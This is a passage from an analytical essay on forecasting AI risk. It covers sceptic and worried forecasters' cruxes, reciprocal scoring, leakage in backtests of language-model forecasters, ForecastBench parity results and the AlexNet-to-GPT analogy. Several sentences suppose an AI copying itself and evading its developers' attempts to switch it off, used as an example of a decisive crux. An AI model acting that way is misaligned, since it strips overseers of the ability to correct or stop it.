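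The same principle limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later believing it is 1%, since a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. The small expected effects of some questions are therefore due partly to the sceptics' low starting estimates and partly to the questions themselves.

Some questions would push the groups further apart. Riley, a worried participant, put the risk at 30%, and would lower that to 15% if the named safety researchers halved their estimates and raise it to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at a billionth and would not change her estimate either way. She also thought the researchers were very unlikely to change their minds. Averaging her forecast with Riley's as before gives an expected gap of about 33 points, up from 30.

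The 5% figure understates how useful the best crux could turn out to be, because it averages over both outcomes and the more dramatic one is less likely. If testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. That rise is tiny in percentage points next to the worried group's 25%, but it would cut the ratio between the two estimates from 250 to 25. A tenfold rise in risk also matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend money on precautions.

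Several cruxes together might also settle more of the disagreement than one would, but the researchers did not ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened. With 22 participants, many of the rankings could be due to chance. There may also be a better question that nobody thought of in those two months.

### The disagreement lies mostly after 2030

The two groups agreed more about the distant future than their estimates for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Sceptics gave a 30% chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable, compared with 40% from the worried group.

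The worried participants and the sceptics differed mainly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very difficult and that people would respond to early signs of danger. Both groups thought most of the dramatic events on the list were unlikely by 2030, so if those events don't happen by then, that would fit either view.

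The two groups also started from different comparisons. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans spread around the world, and feared that humans would fare no better against something more intelligent. A single AI result is unlikely to show which comparison is better.

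The disagreement seems to be about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, also found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in what they expected to happen and why, and much less in their moral values. Evidence could eventually resolve such a dispute, unlike one about values. For now, the most useful evidence would be an event that one side considers nearly impossible and the other does not, such as a powerful AI evading its developers' attempts to switch it off.

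## Can a forecast be scored before the outcome is known?

Nobody knows when, or whether, an AI will evade its developers' attempts to switch it off, and a forecast for 2100 can't be checked against the outcome until then. Anyone who wants to reward careful forecasters sooner has to compare their answers with something else, such as the answers of other careful forecasters.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

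In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate. The closer a forecaster's answer is to the other team's median, the larger the prize. The organisers can pay the prizes without knowing the outcome, so they can ask about events a century away, or about what a policy would do if a government adopted it.

Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can encourage them to seek the truth if they know that one of them always does the research. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If everyone expects the others to say 0, they can all win by saying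 0. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by matching her answer of 500 million. They don't know that figure in advance and can find it only by doing the modelling themselves.

The argument works only if everyone who works hard reaches the same answer. Suppose the organisers ask Anna for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and penalise her by the square of the gap, in percentage points, between her answer and the other team's median. She believes the chance is 10%. If she expects the other team to reason as she does, 10% is her best answer. If she thinks they underestimate AI and will say 2%, she expects a penalty of 64 for saying 10% and none for saying 2%, so her best answer is 2% even if her own estimate is right.

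Karger and colleagues suggest choosing forecasters with strong records, so that nobody expects the others to be biased, and using large teams, so that little information stays private. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. But people who read the same sources can all miss the same thing. The mathematical model behind the method assumes that each forecaster's information is centred on the truth. If everyone's information also contains a shared error $b$, forecaster $i$ sees

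$$\theta_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\theta$ is the true value and $\varepsilon_i$ is that person's own error. In a large team the personal errors roughly cancel, so the median is close to $\theta + b$. The best-paid answer then contains the whole shared error, and someone who worked out $\theta$ exactly would pay a penalty of $b^2$. Since most groups of forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress, a shared error about AI is a realistic worry.

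### Two tests of the method

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about what would be true on 30 June, including oil prices, the weather and the number of new Covid cases. They promised one group that the five people whose answers scored best against the real outcomes would get \$100 each. In a second group, the money would go to the five whose answers were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a third, a lottery would decide who got the money.

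The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so more negative numbers mean greater accuracy. The first column uses only people's middle estimates, and the second also uses their high and low estimates.

| Group | Middle estimates | All estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
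| Superforecasters (17 people) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat the lottery. On the main measure it was about as good as scoring people on outcomes (p = 0.40), and on the second measure it was slightly worse (p = 0.03).

However, the test favoured the method. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so predicting their answers was almost the same task as predicting oil prices or the weather. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants also had more reason to be truthful than if they had been predicting people no more skilled than themselves. For extinction by 2100, no panel can be paid for accuracy in time for the forecast to be useful, and the best available forecasters would have to predict their equals.

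The second study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid and how many lives each of 13 policies would save. The teams could not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly (correlation 0.83). Some of the ranking looks sensible in hindsight, such as the small benefit they expected from banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But they thought a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

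The forecasters' combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. They might have made the same mistakes even if Karger and colleagues had promised to score them on outcomes. But agreement between the teams gave no warning of these mistakes, which the outcomes later exposed. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

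### Do people who predict others well also judge risks well?

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommended reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity, and the 2022 tournament used a version of it. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether skill at predicting others' views was an early sign of reliable long-range forecasts. It found that the people with the most skill gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

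Participants who thought the danger from AI was small may have predicted the group's median forecast well simply because most participants agreed with them. Suppose 70 of 100 participants put a risk at 1%, the other 30 put it at 20%, and each person assumes that the typical participant agrees with them. The 70 will predict the median correctly and the 30 will get it wrong, whatever the real risk is. If the worried participants had been the majority, they would have looked like the better judges. A sceptic about AI risk could argue that the accurate predictors had understood everyone's arguments and still thought the danger was small. That may be true of some of them, but being in the majority is a simpler explanation for their accuracy.

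On the tournament's resolved questions, people who gave low estimates of the risk were no more accurate than people who gave high ones, so the results don't support the sceptics either.

### Forecasting the past

Researchers can also score forecasts quickly by backtesting, which means asking for forecasts of past events using only information available before they happened. In principle, this could test a 30-year forecast in an afternoon. Backtesting works poorly on people because they can't unlearn what happened. Someone who tries to forecast AI from the standpoint of 2015 already knows that language models became important, and will look for the papers that led to them.

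*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that information about the outcome leaks into tests of language models on past events in several ways. This happens even though a language model seems better suited to such tests, because one whose training data ends in 2024 should contain no information about 2025.

The choice of questions in a backtest can give away the answers. For example, a question written in 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that can identify the test as a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and nobody could yet have graded a yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. Questions about AI timelines are especially prone to it. If a backtest in 2026 included the question "Will AGI arrive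 before 2050?", the answer would have to be yes.

Questions that researchers write after the event from news reports can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask unless it had happened.

Search engines can also reveal later events, even when results are limited to older pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although few people connected that date with politics until the Capitol riot in 2021. A model's official knowledge cutoff is also only approximate. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November, but gave the correct date when the prompt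 gave its cutoff as November. Paleka and colleagues concede that the model could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

Telling a model to ignore leaked information does not fix this. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models tried to simulate ignorance of the outcome. Researchers have since tried to correct for leaks instead. For example, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes adjusted scores.

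A backtest can also reward a gamble. Suppose a system had to forecast US politics in 2025 using only what was known in 2023, and the presidential election was a toss-up. The system could pick a winner and base every other answer on that guess. It would score very well half the time, and would be more likely to top the rankings than a system that gave honest probabilities. Similarly, a system that simply assumed fast AI progress would have done very well on questions about AI in 2025 and 2026, and its score alone could not show whether it had good reasons for that assumption.

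Even without leaks or gambles, backtests of current models can cover only the short time since their training data ended. Testing a 30-year forecast would require a capable model trained only on text from before about 1996, and much less of that text is available.

### AI forecasters catch up with people

The answers to questions about the future can't leak, because nobody knows them yet. The Forecasting Research Institute uses such questions in ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. The statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that AI would need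 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one to two years.

Nine months later, Cowen's estimate looked slightly too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the questions from markets and forecasting sites.

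Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024. In that round the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams, where they forecast better and update more often. The institute had itself warned that comparisons with the 2024 scores grow less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

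AI systems also get help from other forecasters. ForecastBench shows entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and one model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. After allowing for the number of tests, none clearly did better. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, and copying the price would have scored 70.9. Superforecasters, who also saw the prices, and Cassi's system came closest to beating them. Much of the skill on these questions therefore comes from the traders, and AI forecasters will have less to rely on for questions that few people trade on.

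Metaculus compares AI forecasts with forecasts people make at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The tie is good evidence that AI has caught up on questions of this type, but the questions are all short-range. The spring contest had 297 questions about events that would resolve by May (Metaculus, 2026).

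A tie also means less if nobody can do much better. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that most forecasting questions are like next month's weather, where chance soon overwhelms skill. Its author had helped compare prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on football, baseball and film revenues, and the markets were barely more accurate. If the best achievable accuracy on ordinary questions is this limited, every competent forecaster will come close to it, and their scores will not show who would do best on a harder question.

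AI systems' forecasting methods may also work best on ordinary questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, says he thinks the main advantage of AI systems is the amount of research they can do. For a question about an Ethiopian election, one system read the results in official Amharic documents. He now thinks analysis and base rates can replace much of the judgement people rely on. That is plausible for elections, which have happened many times. For transformative AI, it is hard to choose a base rate at all, and faster research may not help much with that.

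### The 5% forecast

AI forecasters have already failed on one important question about AI. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters both put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at about 5%. OpenAI's agents began work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 28 August and solved it within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

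The forecast was not unusual for its time. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over about 15 years, that is roughly 6% a year:

$$1 - 0.4^{1/15} \approx 0.06$$

In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and a solution counted only if the AI worked independently and the proof appeared in a journal.

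Someone who had said 50% would have given the actual outcome ten times the probability that the forecasters who said 5% did. One such result could be bad luck, but it matters here because people and AI were both wrong. Their agreement might have seemed reassuring in August, and a scheme that paid each group for predicting the other's answer would have given both nearly the full prize. Even if an AI matches superforecasters on elections, comparing its forecasts about AI with theirs gives little protection against an error they share.

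### Conditional and causal questions

Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe *if* governments pause AI development. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such forecasts in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the questions. Experts told him that AI had improved since then but was probably still worse than top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test.

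Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. If it is dangerous, governments will probably notice, and there is an 80% chance that they pause development. If it is fairly safe, the chance is 20%. A pause halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 20% to 10% if AI is dangerous and from 2% to 1% if it is fairly safe. The correct conditional forecasts are then

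$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{pause}) = 0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 1\% = 8.2\%$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{no pause}) = 0.2 \times 20\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 5.6\%$$

A reader who compared these numbers would conclude that pausing makes a catastrophe more likely, even though it halves the risk. Pausing looks harmful only because governments are more likely to pause when AI is dangerous.

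Karger and colleagues had noticed the same problem with mask mandates, which governments were more likely to impose when Covid was severe. They asked forecasters to imagine that a policy began immediately and nothing else changed. This is the right question, but no outcome can resolve it, so they needed reciprocal scoring.

Alexander also describes asking for a separate forecast in each relevant situation. In the example, the forecaster would compare a pause with no pause, first when AI is dangerous and then when it is fairly safe, and would find that a pause halves the risk in both cases. Ten yes-or-no factors create 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The approach also fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

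### Replaying a game

To check causal forecasts, a researcher would have to rerun history with one thing changed, which is possible in a computer game. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a test on Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players develop societies, discover technologies and fight wars. Forecasters see a report on the state of a game and answer questions about its future, and then the game continues.

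Suppose the researchers save a game, run it 500 times unchanged, and run it another 500 times after giving one player an extra technology. If that player conquers a neighbour in 30% of the first set and 45% of the second, the technology raised the chance of conquest by about 15 percentage points, and the researchers can compare each forecaster's estimate with that figure. They can also ask about events hundreds of turns away and get the answers at once, or collect enough rare disasters to check whether a forecaster's 1% predictions come true 1% of the time.

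One reason for caution about AI forecasters came up in the game. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable language models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but might suddenly change course. They saw the same pattern in simulated epidemics. AI progress may be such a quantity, so a more capable general-purpose model will not necessarily forecast it better.

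Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, and a model may have learned its rules in training. Alexander argues that comparisons between types of question may still carry over. If AI systems lose some accuracy in the game when they move from ordinary questions to conditional ones, and more when they move to causal ones, they may lose similar amounts in reality. Researchers can check the loss on conditional questions against real events, because some real conditions come true, but they can't check the loss on causal questions outside the game. Freeciv's programmers also fixed its list of technologies in advance, so the game can't test how well anyone forecasts the effects of an unprecedented invention.

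## What does the progress from AlexNet to large language models tell us?

People trying to imagine an unprecedented invention often start from the last change that surprised them. For transformative AI, that is usually recent progress in AI. In 2012, a program called AlexNet could name the object in a photograph, though it made many mistakes. Fourteen years later, AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem. Some people conclude that another change of the same size would make AI transformative and could come just as quickly.

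### From photographs to proofs

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. They entered it in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right category was in the program's top five guesses. Their entry got 15.3% of the photographs wrong, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

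AlexNet is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer trains the network by showing it examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Alex Krizhevsky trained it in five or six days on two \$500 graphics chips in his bedroom at his parents' house. Its design was essentially that of a much smaller network from 1989, and it differed mainly in its size, the amount of data and the speed of the chips.

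Language models are also neural networks, but they learn to predict text. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph but barely count to five. When someone asked for its ten favourite animals, it began with "Zebras with a white scar on the back". By 2023 GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on college entrance exams. In September 2026 the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said AGI was here.

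### How much more computing power?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. AlexNet needed about 1.43 billion operations to process one photograph. Training takes roughly three times as many, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter, and Krizhevsky ran through the 1.2 million photographs 90 times. The total is

$$3 \times (1.43 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{6}) \times 90 \approx 4.6 \times 10^{17}$$

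operations. Other estimates agree. Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* cites a calculation that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much training compute as AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) puts Gemini Ultra at $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which implies $5 \times 10^{17}$ for AlexNet.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is about 43 million times as many as AlexNet, or 7.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). GPT-4 came out ten and a half years later, so compute grew by an average of

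$$\left(\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{4.6 \times 10^{17}}\right)^{1/10.5} \approx 5.3$$

times a year. Epoch AI found the same average for the largest models of each year from 2010 to 2024, although growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018.

The growth rate of training compute depends on which model one starts from. Epoch AI's *Training cluster size* lists a 2007 language model, SB-LM, that took three times as much compute as AlexNet and ran on 1,500 processors. From SB-LM to GPT-4, compute grew by a factor of only about 2.8 a year. SB-LM was not a neural network, so someone studying neural networks can reasonably start with AlexNet in 2012. But AlexNet became famous for its results rather than its size, and starting from a small model makes the growth look faster.

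### The analogy as an argument

An analogical argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines it, uses accepted similarities between two things to support the conclusion that they share a further one. The support can be weak or strong. Here the two things are AI's past and AI's future, and the argument needs five premises:

1. AI improved enormously between AlexNet and today's language models.
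2. More compute, better algorithms and better ways of using models caused most of the improvement.
3. These inputs will keep growing at a similar pace.
4. A similar increase in the inputs will bring a similar gain in ability.
5. AI has no further to go to become transformative than it has already come.

Someone might accept the first two premises and give each of the other three a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all three hold is then 34%. This is the probability that the analogy is sound, not the probability of transformative AI, since AI could still become transformative in some other way.

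Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He starts from GPT-2 rather than AlexNet, comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a child in elementary school and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. The progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years. He expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, which would produce AI that outperforms people with PhDs and can do the work of an AI researcher.

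Aschenbrenner reached this date by counting orders of magnitude. Compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms had been reducing the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. He called the combination "effective compute" and estimated that it grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He predicted that it would grow by another 3 to 6 over the next four years, with a best guess of about 5.

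Aschenbrenner added another source of progress, which he called "unhobbling". By this he meant removing the simple limitations that often stop a trained model from using abilities it already has. For example, early language models had to answer mathematics problems immediately, and they did much better once people had them work step by step. He thought similar fixes would turn chatbots into agents that could work on a project for weeks.

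### Aschenbrenner's forecasts in December 2026

The deadline for most of his forecasts is the end of 2027, but many of the results are already clear.

| Forecast in 2024 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training compute of 100 times GPT-4's is very likely, and 1,000 times is plausible | The largest known training run took about 25 times as much |
| AI will soon master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science | AI outscored experts by the end of 2024 |
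| Models will learn to think for much longer before answering | OpenAI released the first such model, o1, within months |
| Models will operate a computer as a person does | GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on a test of computer use |
| The economic value of AI will grow tenfold every year or two | Revenue of the leading companies grew tenfold in about 16 months |
| AI will be able to do nearly all jobs that people can do remotely | Not yet |

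The compute figure is for Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Reaching 100 times GPT-4's compute would take another fourfold increase, which is less than a year's growth at the recent rate. Some newer models may have passed that level without their developers publishing a figure. The revenue estimate combines two figures given earlier, about \$6.4 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2024 and \$100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone by July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in forms, update customer records and install software, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task on the computer-use test.

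This is an impressive record for someone many readers considered extreme. Aschenbrenner was especially good at predicting which limitations companies would remove next. His main claim, about remote jobs, is still unresolved. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which its staff gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own jobs. No model met the standard they expect of an employee. Aschenbrenner's deadline is more than a year away, and the AI Futures Project still thinks there is a realistic possibility of something even more ambitious by then.

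His successful forecasts support his method unevenly. He predicted that models would think for longer and use computers from a list of specific things they could not yet do, and he could have written that list without the analogy to school ages. The forecast that depends most on the analogy is that one more step of the same size leads to AGI, and nobody can check it yet.

### Why start with AlexNet?

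People choose AlexNet as the comparison for today's AI because they know what followed it. Other approaches also impressed researchers but then stalled. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, recalls that in the 1970s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Researchers later put their hopes in expert systems, programs that reason with rules written by people, and these did not lead to general intelligence either. In both periods, an enthusiast could have pointed to recent progress and asked what another step of the same size would bring. A fair test of the analogy would count all the approaches that once looked promising, including the ones that stalled.

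This objection was stronger in 2012, when neural networks were one candidate among many. A forecaster in 2026 only has to judge whether an approach that has worked for fourteen years will keep working. But the hundreds of improved neural networks since AlexNet are part of one history rather than hundreds of independent tests, because nearly all of them relied on the same method and the same boom in investment.

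How large the progress looks also depends on the choice of end point. The change from labelling photographs to proving theorems looks enormous, but progress in household robots looks much smaller. AI researchers in 2016 were too optimistic about when a robot would fold laundry.

### Did more compute cause the progress?

There is good evidence that larger scale caused much of the progress from AlexNet to large language models. AlexNet was mainly an old design at a larger scale, and Epoch AI estimates that larger scale accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. Algorithms also improved steadily. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet fell about tenfold every two years.

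If algorithms improved at that rate throughout, they contributed about 5 orders of magnitude between AlexNet and GPT-4. Adding the 7.6 from compute gives almost 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute. But this total leaves out discoveries that language models also required. AlexNet could only choose among 1,000 labels, so no amount of extra compute would have made it write an essay. Researchers first had to invent the transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models use, and discover that a network trained to predict text picks up many other skills. If transformative AI depends on another such discovery, nobody can predict from growth in compute when that discovery will come.

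Something like this happened soon after Aschenbrenner wrote. In early 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4, and Carlini found it only slightly better on nearly every test. The comparison was a little unfair, because OpenAI had kept improving GPT-4 after its release. AI kept improving, but the largest gains of that period came from a different method than the one that had produced GPT-4. In this method, a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successful attempts.

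Aschenbrenner had expected companies to try this, so he can fairly count it as a success. It also shows why his argument is hard to refute. Unlike compute, "unhobbling" has no unit, and almost any new technique that makes models more useful would count. Predicting that progress will come from more compute or from unhobbling therefore does not rule out much.

### How long can the inputs keep growing?

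Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that compute has grown mainly because companies spend more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Spending cannot grow this fast forever. If compute grows fivefold each year, it would take about 11 years after GPT-4 to grow by another 7.6 orders of magnitude. If GPT-4 cost around \$100 million to train and costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, a single training run in 2034 would cost about \$1.4 trillion.

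Aschenbrenner thinks \$1 trillion is close to the most that companies could afford. His version of the analogy requires a smaller increase, which fits within that limit. Repeating the full increase from AlexNet to GPT-4 would probably exceed it, unless computing gets cheaper much faster than it has.

Training time is another limit. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. Once runs stop getting longer, compute will grow by a factor of about 3 a year instead of 4.8, unless companies add chips faster than they do now.

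Text may run short too. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Aschenbrenner cites an estimate that a large public copy of the web contains only about 30 trillion after some duplicates are removed. Training on the same text again helps at first, but the benefit almost disappears after about 16 repetitions. He saw a real chance that the shortage would stall progress, though he expected companies to find a way around it. They have since found one, at least in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where models can learn from solved problems because a computer can check the answers.

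Money had not run short by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with \$433 million in all of 2023. The inputs therefore seem likely to keep growing for the next year or two, which supports Aschenbrenner's forecast. Growth at this rate through the 2030s is much less certain.

### School ages are not a unit of measurement

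Even if the inputs keep growing, the next step in ability has to be as large as the last one, and someone has to be able to tell whether it is. Measuring progress in school ages makes this sound easier than it is. If a preschooler is about 4 and a high-schooler about 17, another step of 13 years leads to a 30-year-old. But people's general abilities grow far more between 4 and 17 than between 17 and 30. Aschenbrenner's next step leads to the best experts in every field, and hardly anyone reaches that level in the 13 years after high school.

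Aschenbrenner admits that comparing AI models to children of different school ages is highly imperfect. GPT-2 wrote better paragraphs than any preschooler but, unlike most preschoolers, couldn't reliably count to five. By late 2026, AI's abilities were so uneven that no school age described them. It could solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but it still fell short of the standard of an ordinary employee at Epoch AI.

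The least certain premise is that the remaining distance is no greater than the distance AI has covered. Someone could argue that exams were the easy part, because people write down exam questions and answers, while a job also requires knowledge that nobody writes down. Another argument is that once AI can do research, it will help to cover the remaining distance. The history since 2012 doesn't support either view over the other, because it includes no attempts to cover that part of the distance.

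### Analogies that point to slower change

People who expect slower change also use analogies. Carlini compares AI to the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in the three years after its founding in 1958 and another fourfold in the next four. NASA put people on the Moon in 1969. But its share of the budget halved within about five years, and by 2025 nobody had walked on the Moon since 1972. An observer in the 1960s could easily have extended the earlier trend to a Moon base and a landing on Mars.

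Self-driving cars are a popular comparison because they drove well in demonstrations long before anyone could let them drive alone. Reliability explains much of the delay. Suppose that a task has 100 steps and a system gets each step right 99% of the time. It will complete the whole task without a mistake only 37% of the time:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To succeed 90% of the time, the system would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time, which means making a tenth as many errors. Reducing errors that much can take years, during which the system looks almost finished.

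The spread of electricity suggests a different kind of delay. Sarma and colleagues noted that American factories adopted electricity decades before their productivity rose, because owners had to reorganise them to benefit from it.

Carlini also gives a historical comparison that suggests progress could continue. Under Moore's law, each generation of computers helped engineers design the next. If AI helps to build better AI, its progress could last as long as Moore's law did, or even speed up. He takes both this comparison and the one with the space programme seriously, so he advises keeping wide error bars.

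### Does a likeness show a shared cause?

There are so many comparisons available that anyone can find one that suits their view. American officials faced the same problem in the 1960s, when they compared Vietnam with Korea, with Britain's concessions to Hitler at Munich and with a row of falling dominoes. George Ball, an under-secretary of state, compared the war with France's defeat in Indochina, and events proved him right. But he might have been lucky, and it would take several good comparisons to show that he had a talent for choosing them.

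Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised this kind of reasoning in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008). He argued that two things that share one property need not share another unless the same cause produces both. For example, pouring water on the ground resembles rain but does not bring it. He thought such reasoning is especially unreliable when people have a motive for choosing one comparison over another. In *Failure By Analogy*, from the same year, he gave the example of inventors who built aircraft with flapping wings because birds flap theirs. These failed because flapping alone does not produce enough lift.

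He proposed testing a prediction by asking how shocked one could justifiably be if it failed. Astronomers could justifiably be shocked if Mercury appeared in the orbit of Mars, because a well-tested theory predicts where Mercury should be. Someone who expected house prices to rise in 2009 because they had not fallen for twenty years could not justifiably have been shocked to be wrong. The AlexNet analogy falls between these cases. Aschenbrenner can point to a trend that has held over more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is much stronger evidence than a resemblance. But nobody has a theory that predicts how much compute a given job takes, so a stall in 2028 would be surprising without contradicting anything scientists know.

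Yudkowsky's own example has aged badly. He mocked people who expected neural networks to become intelligent because they resemble the brain, and he wrote as if such networks would never think. His defenders reply that he was only rejecting a bad reason for believing in them. Either way, a weak analogy can still have a true conclusion. The Montgolfier brothers believed that smoke lifted their balloon, and it flew anyway because the air inside was hot. The Wright brothers even based their steering on birds, which twist their wings to turn.

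The economist Robin Hanson objected to the distinction between surface and deep similarities. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* he argued that which similarities matter depends on the question. If a hammer and a mask have similar colours and textures, that matters to someone choosing a wall decoration, but it doesn't affect how hard they are to carry.

Hanson's point helps in choosing between the comparisons with AI, because most of them apply to different questions. Electricity is a comparison for how quickly businesses will benefit from AI, and AlexNet is a comparison for what AI will be able to do. Neither has much bearing on the other question, so both could be right, in which case AI would become extremely capable well before it transformed the economy.

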